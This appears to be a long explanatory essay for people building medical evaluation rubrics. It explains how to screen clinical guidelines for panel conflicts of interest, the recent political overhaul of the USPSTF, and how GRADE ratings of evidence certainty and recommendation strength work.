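The check starts with a list of names and roles: the chair and any vice-chairs, the voting members, and the people who reviewed the evidence. An assessment from 2000, cited by the Institute of Medicine, found that 67% of 431 guidelines by specialty societies gave no information about the professionals on the panel. Reporting has probably improved since then, but if a guideline doesn't name its panel, the builder can only record the panel's interests as unknown.

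The next things to check are the panel members' disclosures and the rules they followed in making them. "No conflicts" may mean only that no payment reached the society's threshold. The Japan Diabetes Society let its 2019 guideline authors leave out fees below 500,000 yen (about $4,700) a year from any one company. Murayama (2024), in *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines for diabetes*, found that 55 of the 135 authors declared nothing, though 48 of those 55 had received some company money in the period the declarations covered. Many of those 48 may have followed the society's rule.

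The dates of the disclosures matter too. For the European guideline *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, members filled in forms in 2020 and updated them in March 2025, when the group submitted its draft. A consulting contract signed in 2021 might not have appeared on any form until 2025.

Matching names to the register takes care. For ten Japanese neurology guidelines, Murayama and Senoo searched for every author with a Python script, then removed payments to other doctors with similar names by hand. They also looked up 15 randomly chosen authors manually to test the script. The opposite error, missing someone who is in the register, is harder to notice. For example, a changed surname can make a well-paid consultant appear to have no ties. In *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025)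 looked up presenting surgeons in Open Payments and, when a name did not turn up, tried Google, LinkedIn and the websites of the surgeons' institutions.

The builder then has to choose which years of payments to count. Payments made after publication are weaker evidence of a conflict, although Xun and colleagues count expected interests as well as past and current ones. Murayama's figures for the 2019 diabetes guideline cover 2016 to 2020, and about $15.4 million of the $23.1 million total was paid before 2019. Murayama and Senoo used the same five years for guidelines published as early as 2017, so some of their totals include three full years after publication and overstate what members had received when they made their recommendations. The builder could count the three years before publication, or more if the panel worked for longer than that, and list later payments separately.

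A minimum sum is harder to justify. *Ask a Doctor a Question* cites a JAMA study in which 57% of American physicians received a company payment between 2013 and 2022, excluding research grants, with a median of only $48. If every payment over ten years counted, a panel of randomly chosen physicians would have a conflicted majority more often than not. But Doherty, Lines and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Elephant in the Operating Room* that small sums matter, because doctors who accept even one sponsored meal prescribe more of the promoted brand. The evidence is observational, and doctors who already like a drug may be more willing to accept the meal. It seems best to report the results with no minimum and with one or two different minimums, so readers can see whether the choice changes the verdict.

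A payment matters to a criterion only if the payer has a stake in the recommendation behind it. On the invented panel that debated calcium scores, the cardiologist's fees from a seller of cholesterol drugs count, but fees from a company that makes only asthma inhalers would not. Ties to competitors should count too. *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* barred members from voting if they had ties to the maker of a relevant drug or device or to a rival firm. According to the Institute of Medicine, Eli Lilly was the main funder of treatment guidelines for severe sepsis while it was marketing a drug for the condition, and many panel members had relationships with the company. Lilly and the panel maintained that the recommendations rested on high-quality trials. A builder can match companies to products for each criterion, and may reject some of a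 guideline's advice while keeping the rest.

The last step is to find out who voted. A German guideline on throat cancer, *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, records that its two coordinators had conflicts relevant to only two sections and abstained from voting on those. Guidelines rarely give such detail, at least in anaesthesia. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* covered 12 years of guidelines in leading journals and found only seven that described how the developers had managed conflicts.

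The standards can give different results even when the information is complete. Suppose the calcium-score panel has twelve members, and a register search finds payments to seven of them. Five received more than $1,000 in the three years before publication, and three of those five were paid by companies that sell cholesterol drugs. One of the three abstained on the statin recommendation, and the chair has no ties. If only payments above $1,000 from relevant companies count, the panel passes the Institute of Medicine's rule, since three of twelve is a minority. It fails the Guidelines International Network's test because two members with direct financial conflicts voted. It also gets a red flag under Lenzer and colleagues' criteria.

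### How common payments are

The 2026 review *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports on 37 studies with 14,764 guideline authors, of whom 45% had at least one conflict of interest. The share ranged from 6% to 100% across studies. Eight studies gave average payments per author, which ranged from $578 to $242,300. Because panels vary so much, a rubric builder can't assume that one is typical and has to look up its financial ties.

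The review also covers the 2022 edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, the American manual that defines psychiatric diagnoses. Of the 92 U.S.-based physicians who served as panel or task force members, 55 (60%) had received industry payments. Rubrics on mental health could easily take diagnostic criteria from the manual, even though it is not a treatment guideline.

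The two Japanese studies give enough detail to show how setting a minimum payment changes the number of authors counted. Both used a public database that an independent research group compiles from the disclosures of companies in the main drug-industry association. The table shows how many authors received more than each amount in total from 2016 to 2020.

| Total over five years | Diabetes guideline, 135 authors (Murayama) | Ten neurology guidelines, 284 authors (Murayama and Senoo) |
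|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 129 (95.6%) | 236 (83.1%) |
| More than $10,000 | 100 (74.1%) | 159 (56.0%) |
| More than $50,000 | 82 (60.7%) | 80 (28.2%) |
| More than $100,000 | 64 (47.4%) | 46 (16.2%) |

Even if only payments of at least $50,000 count as a conflict, most members of the diabetes panel have one. That isn't true of the neurology authors as a group, but their payments varied widely between panels. The average was $160,441 per author for the Parkinson's disease guideline and $14,842 for the myotonic dystrophy guideline. Neither study matched payments to the products the guidelines recommend, so some of the money may have come from companies with no stake in the advice.

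The rule about chairs is harder to satisfy by adjusting the minimum. The chair of the diabetes guideline received $207,889 in the three years before it was published. All ten neurology chairs and nine vice-chairs received payments, averaging $118,450, compared with $44,593 for other authors. Murayama and Senoo conclude that none of the ten guidelines met the international recommendations. A rubric builder who applied those rules strictly would have to exclude all ten, and probably many more Japanese guidelines, since studies of other specialties in Japan found similar shares of authors with financial conflicts.

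### What a payment search misses

A search can only find payments that the register covers. In Australia, drug companies have reported payments to doctors since 2015, but device companies don't have to. Doherty and colleagues found reported payments to 1.6% of Australian orthopaedic surgeons over nine years, while in the United States, where the register includes devices, the figure is about 65%. Finding no payments to an Australian surgeon is therefore almost no evidence that the surgeon has no ties to a maker of artificial hips. Japan's disclosures follow voluntary industry guidance, with no penalty for errors. Disclosures about individual doctors there cover lectures, consulting and writing, but leave out meals, travel and royalties. Some other countries have no register, and international panels often include members from several countries.

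The absence of a record in Open Payments does not show that a foreign member, a statistician or a patient representative has no conflicts. A patient representative, for example, may work for a charity with drug-company funding. In *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators*, Su, Hammadeh and colleagues (2026) describe research payments as the largest category in Open Payments by value. Some of this money goes through teaching hospitals and other organisations before it reaches the physicians who lead the trials. A search limited to consulting fees and meals would miss research payments altogether, and a search limited to payments made directly to the member would miss those that go through an organisation. The builder also has to check a medical society's own accounts or sponsor lists for money it receives for its annual congress.

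Payment registers don't show interests that involve no company payment, such as the invented radiologist's stake in more scans. But panel members' specialties are usually public, and they can affect judgement. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of 22 studies on this effect, which found that people who performed a procedure were generally more likely to rate it appropriate for more kinds of patient. A builder can at least count how many members make their living from the test or treatment that a criterion recommends.

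The builder can also find the member who spent twenty years defending the calcium score by comparing the panel's names with the reference list beneath the advice. The Institute of Medicine counts it as an intellectual conflict when a member has written a paper directly related to a recommendation. The Japanese oesophageal cancer guideline applied a similar test and barred anyone who had written a supporting paper from voting. This check will flag many good researchers, so a match should prompt a closer look at the recommendation before anyone rejects it. Lenzer and colleagues suggest that members also state their opinion of a treatment when they are nominated and again when the panel finishes, which would help reveal a stacked panel, though few builders will find such statements today.

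### When the best experts have ties

The main objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. Someone who ran a drug's trials may know of design flaws that are hard to find in print, and companies have good reason to hire such people. The Institute of Medicine concedes that some of these experts may be irreplaceable. Lenzer and colleagues answer that many experts have no conflicts, even in subspecialties.

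Both may be right, depending on the field. In nine years of Australian data, Doherty and colleagues found reported drug-company payments to 1.3% of emergency physicians and 52.8% of dermatologists. Even in dermatology, nearly half had no reported payment. But guideline panels usually want leading specialists, and the higher payments to chairs of the Japanese neurology guidelines suggest that companies want them too.

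One remedy is to let experts inform the panel without giving them a vote. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care did this for its *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*. Clinical experts joined working-group discussions and reviewed documents, but had no say in the recommendations. The *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* for gallbladder inflammation lets members with significant conflicts discuss the evidence but excludes them from the final discussion and the vote, and an auditor checks that the panel follows the procedure. This is stronger than a ban on voting alone, because a respected specialist can persuade other members without voting. The encephalitis group was much less strict. It told members about relevant conflicts before each discussion and barred nobody from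 voting.

Another remedy is to put methodologists in charge, meaning people such as epidemiologists and statisticians who specialise in evaluating evidence. For its guidelines on preventing blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians gave methodologists without conflicts the final responsibility for summarising the evidence and rating its quality, while clinical experts with some ties helped to write the recommendations. A methodologist may miss something a specialist would notice, such as a trial dose that nobody uses in practice, so the experts still have to take part in some of the work.

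A rubric builder should check who wrote the evidence summary and who voted on the recommendation, because a chair may not vote. For the *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline* to the Eastern Mediterranean, a methodologist and a rheumatologist led the final meeting together, but only the rheumatologist voted. If none of the people who wrote the summary or voted had relevant ties, another expert's consulting fees are a poor reason to discard the advice. But panels often rely on members to declare the conflicts that would disqualify them, as the oesophageal cancer panel did, so the builder should still search the register for everyone who voted.

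## Preferring bodies kept apart from industry, such as USPSTF and Cochrane

Searching payment registers for every voter on every panel is slow, and a rubric builder with hundreds of source guidelines may never finish. As a shortcut, the builder can decide once that an institution has good conflict-of-interest rules, then use its recommendations without looking up each panel member.

Choosing one body kept apart from industry can settle the source of many criteria at once. If forty lines of a dataset concern cancer screening, the builder can take them all from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) instead of investigating a different specialty society for each organ. Some of these bodies also have one team review the evidence and other people decide what to recommend, jobs that society panels often combine. A specialist who favours a treatment then has less chance to shape both the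 summary of the trials and the advice. Choosing an institution in advance also helps keep the builder from examining guidelines more harshly when they contain unwelcome advice.

### How the task force reaches a grade

The USPSTF dates from 1984 and has 16 volunteer members. It relies on staff from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It covers screening tests, counselling and preventive medicines, according to AHRQ's *Nominate a New U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Member*. The coalition Friends of AHRQ (2025) counted nearly 300 USPSTF recommendations on 90 topics by July 2025.

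For each topic, the members first settle a research plan listing the questions they need evidence to answer. AHRQ then commissions a systematic review from an Evidence-based Practice Center, a research group outside the panel. The members use the review to judge how large the service's net benefit (its benefits minus its harms) is for people without symptoms, and how certain they are of it. These two judgements determine the grade. The members publish a draft for comment before voting on the final text. The last column of the table shows how a rubric builder could use each grade.

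| Grade | The panel's judgement | A criterion it could support |
|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of a substantial net benefit | Points for recommending the service to the group named |
| B | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one | The same |
| C | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit | Points for discussing whether it suits this patient |
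| D | At least moderate certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm | A penalty for recommending it to that group |
| I | Too little evidence to judge | Points for explaining that the evidence is insufficient |

An I is easy to misuse. It is not advice against a service, so a rubric shouldn't penalise a model for mentioning one.

A and B grades also have legal force, because most private health plans must cover those services free of charge. More than 150 million people with private insurance rely on that rule, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Pink ribbons won't keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026). A company that sells a screening test therefore has a lot to gain from a B grade. The panel has long kept cost out of the grade for the same reason, although the law that governs it mentions cost-effectiveness.

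Choosing the task force over a specialty society can change which answers earn points. The invented rubric gave 8 points for advising a 58-year-old man with a calcium score of 140 to discuss a statin, which follows the cardiologists' 2018 guideline. That same year, the task force gave an I to adding calcium scores to the usual estimate of heart risk. Its 2022 statement on statins gives a B to their use in people aged 40 to 75 who have at least one risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure, and a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of at least 10%. A criterion based on these statements would give points for asking about blood pressure and smoking and working out the man's risk, but none for acting on the calcium score alone. The cardiologists' advice may still be more useful to him, since he already has the score and wants to know what to do about it.

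The rules on members' interests also used to be strict. Members declared their interests in the topics under review and could be excluded from a discussion or vote. HHS applied a stronger safeguard earlier, asking candidates to sell conflicting investments before they joined.

### What Cochrane controls

Cochrane is an international research organisation that publishes systematic reviews. Under the policy in force since October 2020, a company with a stake in a review's findings cannot fund or conduct the review, and its employees cannot be authors. At least two-thirds of the authors must have no relevant financial conflicts, and the first and last authors must have none. In a team of six, two people could have consulted for the maker of a drug under review, as long as neither was the first or last author. Authors must also declare non-financial interests. Someone who ran a trial may join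 the team that reviews it, but other members must extract that trial's data and assess its quality.

These rules are tighter than the Institute of Medicine's standard for guideline panels, which requires only that members with conflicts be a minority. However, they apply to the reviewers, not to the trials. If companies ran every trial of a drug and left the disappointing ones unpublished, reviewers with no conflicts could still overestimate its benefit.

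Cochrane reviews give findings but not the recommendations a rubric needs. Cochrane's 2013 review of statins for people without heart disease estimated that if 1,000 of them took a statin for five years, about 18 would avoid a heart attack, stroke or other major event. Someone still has to decide whether that benefit justifies a daily pill, and for whom. If the rubric's physicians decide, they are doing a guideline panel's job, and their conflicts of interest matter just as a panel's would. A builder who uses Cochrane to avoid conflicted panels should therefore ask the rubric writers for disclosures too. A criterion that rewards a model for stating the finding accurately requires less judgement, but it is also less helpful to a patient deciding whether to take a statin.

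### NICE and the World Health Organization

Chen and colleagues' retrieval system included Britain's NICE and the World Health Organization (WHO) among its approved sites. Both write recommendations and cover treatment as well as prevention, so they fill some of the gaps that the task force and Cochrane leave.

NICE publishes its committee members' interests and normally keeps people with a direct financial interest in a topic out of decisions on it. But it advises the National Health Service, so its committees consider whether a treatment is good value for that service. A model that learned NICE's recommendations as purely medical advice might tell an American patient that a drug isn't recommended when the main objection was its price in England. WHO also collects declarations of interest, uses separately prepared evidence reviews, and has an internal committee check guidelines before publication.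 Its recommendations have to suit countries with very different resources, so national bodies often adapt them.

WHO and NICE are not independent of governments. Member states pay for much of WHO's work, and the British government funds NICE. In December 2025, as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices, the British government agreed to raise the limit on what NICE counts as good value for a new medicine. That change could alter NICE's advice even if no company pays a committee member.

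### Questions with no independent source

The task force's 90 topics cover a small part of what people ask a medical chatbot. It advises on preventive care for people without symptoms, provided in primary care or by referral from it. It has recommendations on screening for depression but none on which antidepressant to try after the first one fails, and nothing for the 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who asked how many years they had left.

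NICE and WHO help with common diseases, but for many specialist questions the only detailed guideline comes from a professional society. Examples include how to adjust a rare drug combination, when to repeat an operation, or what to do about an unexpected finding on a scan. A builder who accepts only independent bodies must leave such questions out or rely on the judgement of the physicians who write the rubric. Leaving them out would tilt the dataset heavily toward prevention, with hardly any testing of specialist care.

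A more practical policy is to look for an independent source first. If there isn't one, the builder can use a society guideline after checking its AGREE II ratings and industry payments to its panel members. This policy still assumes that an independent body will stay independent after the builder chooses it.

### The secretary's power over the panel

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (June 2025), businesses and individuals with religious objections to insuring HIV-prevention drugs argued that USPSTF members held too much power for people the Senate had not confirmed. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument 6 to 3, reasoning that the health secretary appoints the members, can remove them at will and can review their recommendations before they take effect. The ruling preserved free preventive care by confirming the secretary's control over the task force.

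The USPSTF normally meets in March, July and November, and members need these meetings to vote. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cancelled the 10 July 2025 meeting three days beforehand, according to a Senate resolution from Senator Angus King's office. HHS then called off the November meeting and cited the government shutdown, as Axios' *Obamacare coverage panel meeting postponed by shutdown* (2025) reported. Nineteen senators, in a letter published by King's office (2026), dated the last meeting to March 2025. Reuters wrote in September 2026 that the panel had last met a year earlier, but the senators' account of the cancelled meetings rules that out.

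In March 2026 HHS postponed another USPSTF meeting. By then five members' terms had ended and nobody had replaced them. Alex Krist, a former chair, told Howard and Luhby (2026) in *The task force that shapes Americans’ preventive care has not met* that the panel usually issues 20 to 25 guidelines a year but issued only about five in 2025. HHS later moved the July 2026 meeting to late August. SGIM's *Health Policy News July 13, 2026* (2026), a bulletin from a society of general internists, reports that the department attributed the delay to many membership applications and changes of leadership. The August meeting did not take place either.

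In letters dated 11 May 2026, Kennedy removed the panel's two leaders, John Wong and Esa Davis, before their terms ended. USPSTF's *2025 Appointment of New Chair and Vice Chair* (2025) lists both as vice chairs and Michael Silverstein as chair. Silverstein's term ended in March 2026, which may be why some news reports called Wong the chair and Davis the vice chair. Others called them co-chairs.

On 17 September 2026, Kennedy named eight new members, half the panel. Reuters lists two heart specialists, a gastroenterologist, a radiologist, a paediatric cancer and blood specialist, a paediatrician, a family physician and an expert in health finance.

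### The department's reasons and the critics' case

Kennedy told Wong and Davis that their removal was "administrative in nature" and unrelated to their performance, according to Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Fires Leaders of Preventative Services Advisory Panel*. He wrote that he wanted to avoid uncertainty that could threaten the validity of the panel's future actions. Luhby (2026), in *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*, notes that the letter did not specify the risk. A review of appointments makes some sense after a court case about how secretaries appoint members, but it doesn't explain why Kennedy invited both doctors to reapply.

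He had been blunter in Congress that April, calling the panel "lackadaisical and negligent for 20 years" and promising more meetings and more transparency, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS seeks to remake preventive services task force* (2026). The complaint about too few meetings is weak, since his own department had cancelled or postponed three in a row. On transparency, Neergaard (2026) points out in *RFK Jr. fires leaders of group that sets guidelines* that the panel already held public meetings, took comments on drafts and published its evidence.

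The Society for Heart Attack Prevention and Eradication told Kennedy that the old panel's recommendations lagged "far behind contemporary science", according to *What's going on with the USPSTF?* (Becker's ASC, 2026). The society has an intellectual interest here, because it has long campaigned for heart scans in people without symptoms, which the task force has declined to endorse. But slowness is a fair criticism of a panel that waits for long trials. Some Republican doctors in Congress and a conservative watchdog group accused the panel of left-wing bias. Fox News' *Healthcare cost flashpoint exacerbated by shutdown crisis* reports that the watchdog's evidence included Silverstein's statement that the panel was dedicated to health equity. Someone would still have to show that this stated priority changed a grade.

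Critics of the overhaul worry about interference and the choice of members. Silverstein told Neergaard that the administration had stopped the panel from publishing its final update on cervical cancer screening. He and Wong said the blocked text endorsed self-testing as an alternative to Pap smears, according to HealthDay's *RFK Jr fires two leaders of major US health task force*. If their account is right, then months before any new member joined, political control was already affecting what the public could read.

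The panel used to be mostly primary care doctors, with specialists as advisers. Stein (2026), in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members*, reports a fear that specialists will recommend more mammograms and colonoscopies than people need, leading to false alarms and risky follow-up procedures. The Institute of Medicine's review of 22 studies gives this fear some support, because it found that people who perform a procedure tend to favour it. But the fear is still a prediction about these eight people, and the panel's questions in November did not confirm it.

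### Waivers and the November meeting

In November 2026, The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026) reported, from records obtained by the New York Times, that HHS had given four of the new members waivers to serve despite financial conflicts. STAT obtained documents showing waivers for all 16 members, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). The counts may differ because the general waivers also cover members with little to declare. UA.News' *US senators introduce bill on conflicts of interest in medical panel*, citing STAT, adds that some members own shares in drug and device companies and two have private practices that could profit from the panel's advice. Senators Angus King and Elizabeth Warren have introduced a bill to write conflict rules into law.

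The panel finally met on 19 and 20 November 2026. AcademyHealth, an association of health services researchers that campaigns for AHRQ, published a detailed account based partly on Washington Post reporting. It is a critic of the overhaul, so its praise is stronger evidence than its complaints. It reported that members asked whether services do more good than harm in people without symptoms, which is the right question, and it welcomed the livestreaming of much of the meeting.

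On the first day, the panel took up three recommendations that the previous members had drafted, on cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and depression around childbirth. Three new members had to sit out the cervical cancer discussion because of conflicts. According to a New York Times report quoted by health journalist Schwitzer (2026) in *Kennedy & crew's chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages*, all three held waivers despite owning shares in large drug and biotech companies. Recusal is a real safeguard, and many specialty societies do less. But it leaves fewer people to decide, and under the old rules such candidates would not have joined the panel.

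Some members said that HHS officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation after the panel finished its work, removing references to race and ethnicity. They asked whether the text could go out for public comment again. Officials said the changes were editorial, and members disagreed. Outsiders can't tell who is right without comparing the two versions. This dispute is the most important part of the meeting for rubric builders, because they copy criteria from the published wording, which may differ from what the panel agreed to.

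Three experts chosen by AHRQ staff opened the second day with two hours of talks. All three disclosed advisory roles with drug companies and argued for more screening. No systematic review accompanied the talks. The speakers acknowledged that evidence of long-term benefit in people at ordinary risk is limited. HHS maintains that the talks have no influence on the panel's topics or results. If the panel grades these services later, a builder should check that it commissioned an independent review first.

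AHRQ's director, Roger Klein, said that the agency would publish members' non-financial conflicts but not their financial ones, because the forms are confidential. Open Payments won't fill the gap, because its ownership reports exclude publicly traded shares, including those of most large drug companies. A search of Open Payments could therefore find nothing for a member who had to leave the room because of a shareholding.

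The reason for trusting the grades without checking them has weakened, though none of this shows that a company or an official has changed a grade.

The federal vaccine advisory committee is a parallel case. Kennedy dismissed all its members in 2025 and appointed replacements. According to the senators' letter, the vaccine schedules then changed, professional societies issued rival schedules, and a court ruled preliminarily that Kennedy's efforts were probably illegal.

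### Separate checks for industry and politics

Freedom from industry ties and freedom from political control need separate checks, because a body can pass either one and fail the other.

| Source | Industry ties | Political control |
|---|---|---|
| Specialty society guideline | Often substantial, so check the panel | Usually slight |
| Task force statement from 2018 or 2022 | Strict entry rules for members | The secretary had the power, with no known edits |
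| Task force text from November 2026 | Waivers, and financial details withheld | Disputed edits and a recently replaced half of the panel |
| Cochrane review | Limits on authors and funders | No government approves the text, though public grants matter |

To check for political influence, a builder can ask who appoints and removes the members, whether anyone outside the panel can change or block its text, and whether anyone has done so. Comparing the public draft with the final version will reveal some edits but not whether the panel or an official made them, so a substantial change with no published explanation calls for a closer look.

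A criterion should also give the version and date of the recommendation it is based on. "The USPSTF recommends" could refer to the 2018 statement on cervical screening, the draft that followed it, or the text that officials edited in 2026. The meaning of the grades may also change. At the November meeting, members proposed a working group on cost-effectiveness. If cost becomes part of the grade, a service could get a C because it is expensive, and a model trained on a criterion that recorded only the letter would learn that the service's benefit was small. "USPSTF, statins for adults aged 40 to 75, August 2022, grade B" avoids the confusion and takes one line in a provenance record, the stored data linking a criterion to its source.

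Choosing guidelines by institution saves work, but it makes many criteria depend on one source, so the date of each recommendation matters more. A slanted guideline from one society may affect a handful of criteria. If a dataset takes all its prevention advice from the USPSTF and updates automatically, a single edit in Washington could change every prevention criterion and affect any model trained on them.

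Keeping only the older statements works for a while, but the 2018 advice on cervical screening will become harder to defend each year as new trials appear. When the task force replaces a statement, the builder can compare the old and new texts and read the outside research group's evidence review. If the grade has changed and the evidence hasn't, the builder should keep the new version out of the rubric until someone can explain the change.

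## Judging each criterion by the evidence beneath it

Outsiders can examine the evidence no matter who sits on the panel, so a changed grade looks suspicious when the evidence has not changed. Some researchers would base the whole screen on examining the evidence. They would judge each criterion by its supporting studies and use the guideline mainly to find them.

Judging each criterion by its evidence is attractive because it can separate a guideline's well-supported advice from its weaker advice, even when the panel had conflicts of interest. In 2004, nine experts updated the US government's cholesterol guideline, and eight of them had financial ties to companies that made statins. A rubric builder who applied a strict rule about panels would discard the whole document, including its well-supported advice to give statins to people who already had heart disease. In one trial of 4,444 such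 patients, 8% of those taking simvastatin died over about five years, compared with 12% of those taking a placebo. The update also offered doctors a lower cholesterol target for patients at the highest risk, but this had weaker support because the trials had compared drugs and doses, not targets.

A recommendation can also have weak support without any apparent conflict of interest. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts until they were three. No company obviously stood to profit, so a payment search would probably have found nothing concerning. But the evidence was thin, and the academy dropped the advice in 2008. A trial published in 2015 found that feeding peanut to high-risk infants early cut peanut allergy by about 80%.

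An evidence check also works where a payment search fails, such as in countries with no payment register. It can catch advice that a panel member favours for intellectual rather than financial reasons. But judging the evidence takes more than reading the letter or number printed beside a recommendation.

### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

Many guideline organisations use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of a body of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. In 2025 its developers published a simplified version in seven BMJ papers. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) opens the series with an overview.

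Assessors first define the question by specifying the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes. They then rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. A drug can therefore have high-certainty evidence for lowering cholesterol and low-certainty evidence for preventing deaths, and assessors should judge a criterion about deaths by the second rating.

Randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies of treatments start at low, according to Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Core GRADE 4*. Non-randomised studies start lower because people who choose a treatment differ from those who don't, and statistical adjustment rarely removes all the differences.

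Assessors then look for reasons to lower the rating. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason to rate down | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The studies had flaws in design or conduct | Patients knew whether they were taking the drug, and reported their own pain |
| Imprecision | The studies had too few people or events | The result fits both a large benefit and some harm |
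| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Three trials found a benefit and three found none |
| Indirectness | The studies answer a slightly different question | Trials in people over 70 support advice for people of 50 |
| Publication bias | Disappointing results probably stayed unpublished | Every trial is small and the manufacturer paid for most of them |

Core GRADE gives rough thresholds for judging risk of bias. Assessors label each study as low or high risk and check how much each group contributes to the combined result. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight (more than 55% or 65%, depending on the threshold), assessors usually lower the certainty rating. If low-risk studies carry a fair share, assessors compare the two groups' results. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of steroids for pneumonia in which six high-risk trials suggested that the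 drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three low-risk trials suggested one day. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. A criterion that rewarded a model's answer for including a four-day reduction would be wrong, even though some trials supported that figure.

The direction of a bias matters too. If a flaw would have made a treatment look worse than it is, and the treatment still looks good, assessors have no reason to lower the rating.

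Inconsistent results sometimes have an explanation, such as a treatment that works better in younger people. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) advises trusting such a difference more if the researchers predicted it and its direction beforehand. If the difference is credible, each group of patients gets its own summary and rating. A rubric builder who then applies the rating for younger patients to a question from an 80-year-old is using the wrong rating.

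Assessors can also raise the rating of non-randomised studies that have no serious flaws. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 may justify raising it one level, and a relative risk above 5 or below 0.2 may justify two, because hidden differences between patients are unlikely to produce effects that large. Observational studies of infants who slept on their fronts found odds of sudden death about 4.5 times as high as for those on their backs, enough to raise the rating from low to moderate. A steady rise in effect with dose can also justify a higher rating, but it can mislead. Several studies once found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but heavier coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the real cause.

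Some treatments don't need a trial. Nobody will randomise people in anaphylactic shock to go without adrenaline, so a builder who accepted only criteria supported by trials would lose some of the most important advice in medicine. Harms can also be certain without a trial when they happen only to people who had the procedure. For example, a study of more than 97,000 people who had colonoscopies gives trustworthy figures for bleeding (1.64 per 1,000) and perforation (0.85 per 1,000).

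The result is one of four levels: high, moderate, low or very low. It depends a good deal on how the assessors frame the question, so two groups can follow the same rules and reach different levels. Suppose one group asks whether people with high calcium scores do better on a statin, and finds only studies that followed people who did or did not take one, with a combined relative risk of 0.7 (an invented figure). The rating starts at low, and 0.7 is not extreme enough to raise it, so it stays at low or falls further. Another group might start with randomised trials of statins in people at similar overall risk. That evidence starts at high, and the group lowers it one level, to moderate, for indirectness because the trials did not select people by calcium score.

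### From certainty to strength

A panel cannot base a recommendation on the certainty of the evidence alone. It also weighs benefits against harms and burdens and considers what patients value. If it takes a population perspective, it may also consider cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness. The panel makes a strong recommendation when the advantages clearly outweigh the disadvantages and a conditional one when the balance is closer, as Guyatt (2025) explains in *Core GRADE 7*.

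High certainty can therefore lead to conditional advice. Researchers may be sure that statins prevent some heart attacks, while many people offered a statin would still rather not take a daily pill. According to a transplant guideline, *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, almost every informed patient can be expected to follow its strong recommendations. Most can be expected to agree with its conditional ones and a substantial number to decline. For these, the guideline advises clinicians to spend time helping each patient decide.

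An evidence check can also miss a conflict of interest here. Even when the trials are excellent and the certainty of the evidence is high, a panel with ties to the manufacturer may be too quick to decide that a small benefit is worth the burden of treatment. A builder who stores only "high certainty" won't see that judgement, but storing the strength of the recommendation separately at least shows that the panel made it.

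The meaning of certainty also differs slightly between systematic reviews and guidelines. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* explains that in a review it refers to how close the estimate probably is to the true effect, while in a guideline it refers to whether the estimate is good enough to support the recommendation. A Cochrane review and a guideline can rate the same trials differently without either being wrong, so a provenance record should name the source of the rating.

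### Strong advice on weak evidence

When certainty in the evidence is low, Guyatt expects recommendations to be conditional except in special circumstances. GRADE's developers had earlier described five such circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, gives the example of avian flu. WHO strongly recommended oseltamivir because avian flu killed many of its victims, no good alternative existed, and evidence from seasonal flu suggested that the drug might help.

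*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined Irish national guidelines and sorted 57 strong recommendations of this kind into the five situations.

| Situation | Example | Strong advice | Irish recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment may save lives in a deadly illness | Oseltamivir for avian flu | For the treatment | 36 |
| The benefit is doubtful and the harm is certain | Screening that leads to harmful follow-up but may not help | Against | 14 |
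| Two options may work equally well and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics before radiotherapy or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma | For the safer or cheaper option | 6 |
| Two options work equally well and one may be riskier or dearer | Choosing among blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Against the riskier or dearer option | 1 |
| The harm could be catastrophic | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against | 0 |

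Nearly two-thirds of the Irish recommendations fall under the first situation. This exception is reasonable because a dying patient has little to lose. But a panel with drug-company ties could stretch it more easily than the others, because it allows firm advice to treat even when the benefit is uncertain.

Panels often go beyond these exceptions. Of 456 recommendations in 116 WHO guidelines, 160 (35%) were strong even though the evidence was of low or very low certainty. The share was almost the same in 17 guidelines from the Endocrine Society, a US-based association of specialists (121 of 357, or 34%). *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* reports that these WHO recommendations were often inconsistent with GRADE guidance. A builder who prefers WHO guidelines because of WHO's conflict-of-interest rules can therefore still adopt overconfident advice.

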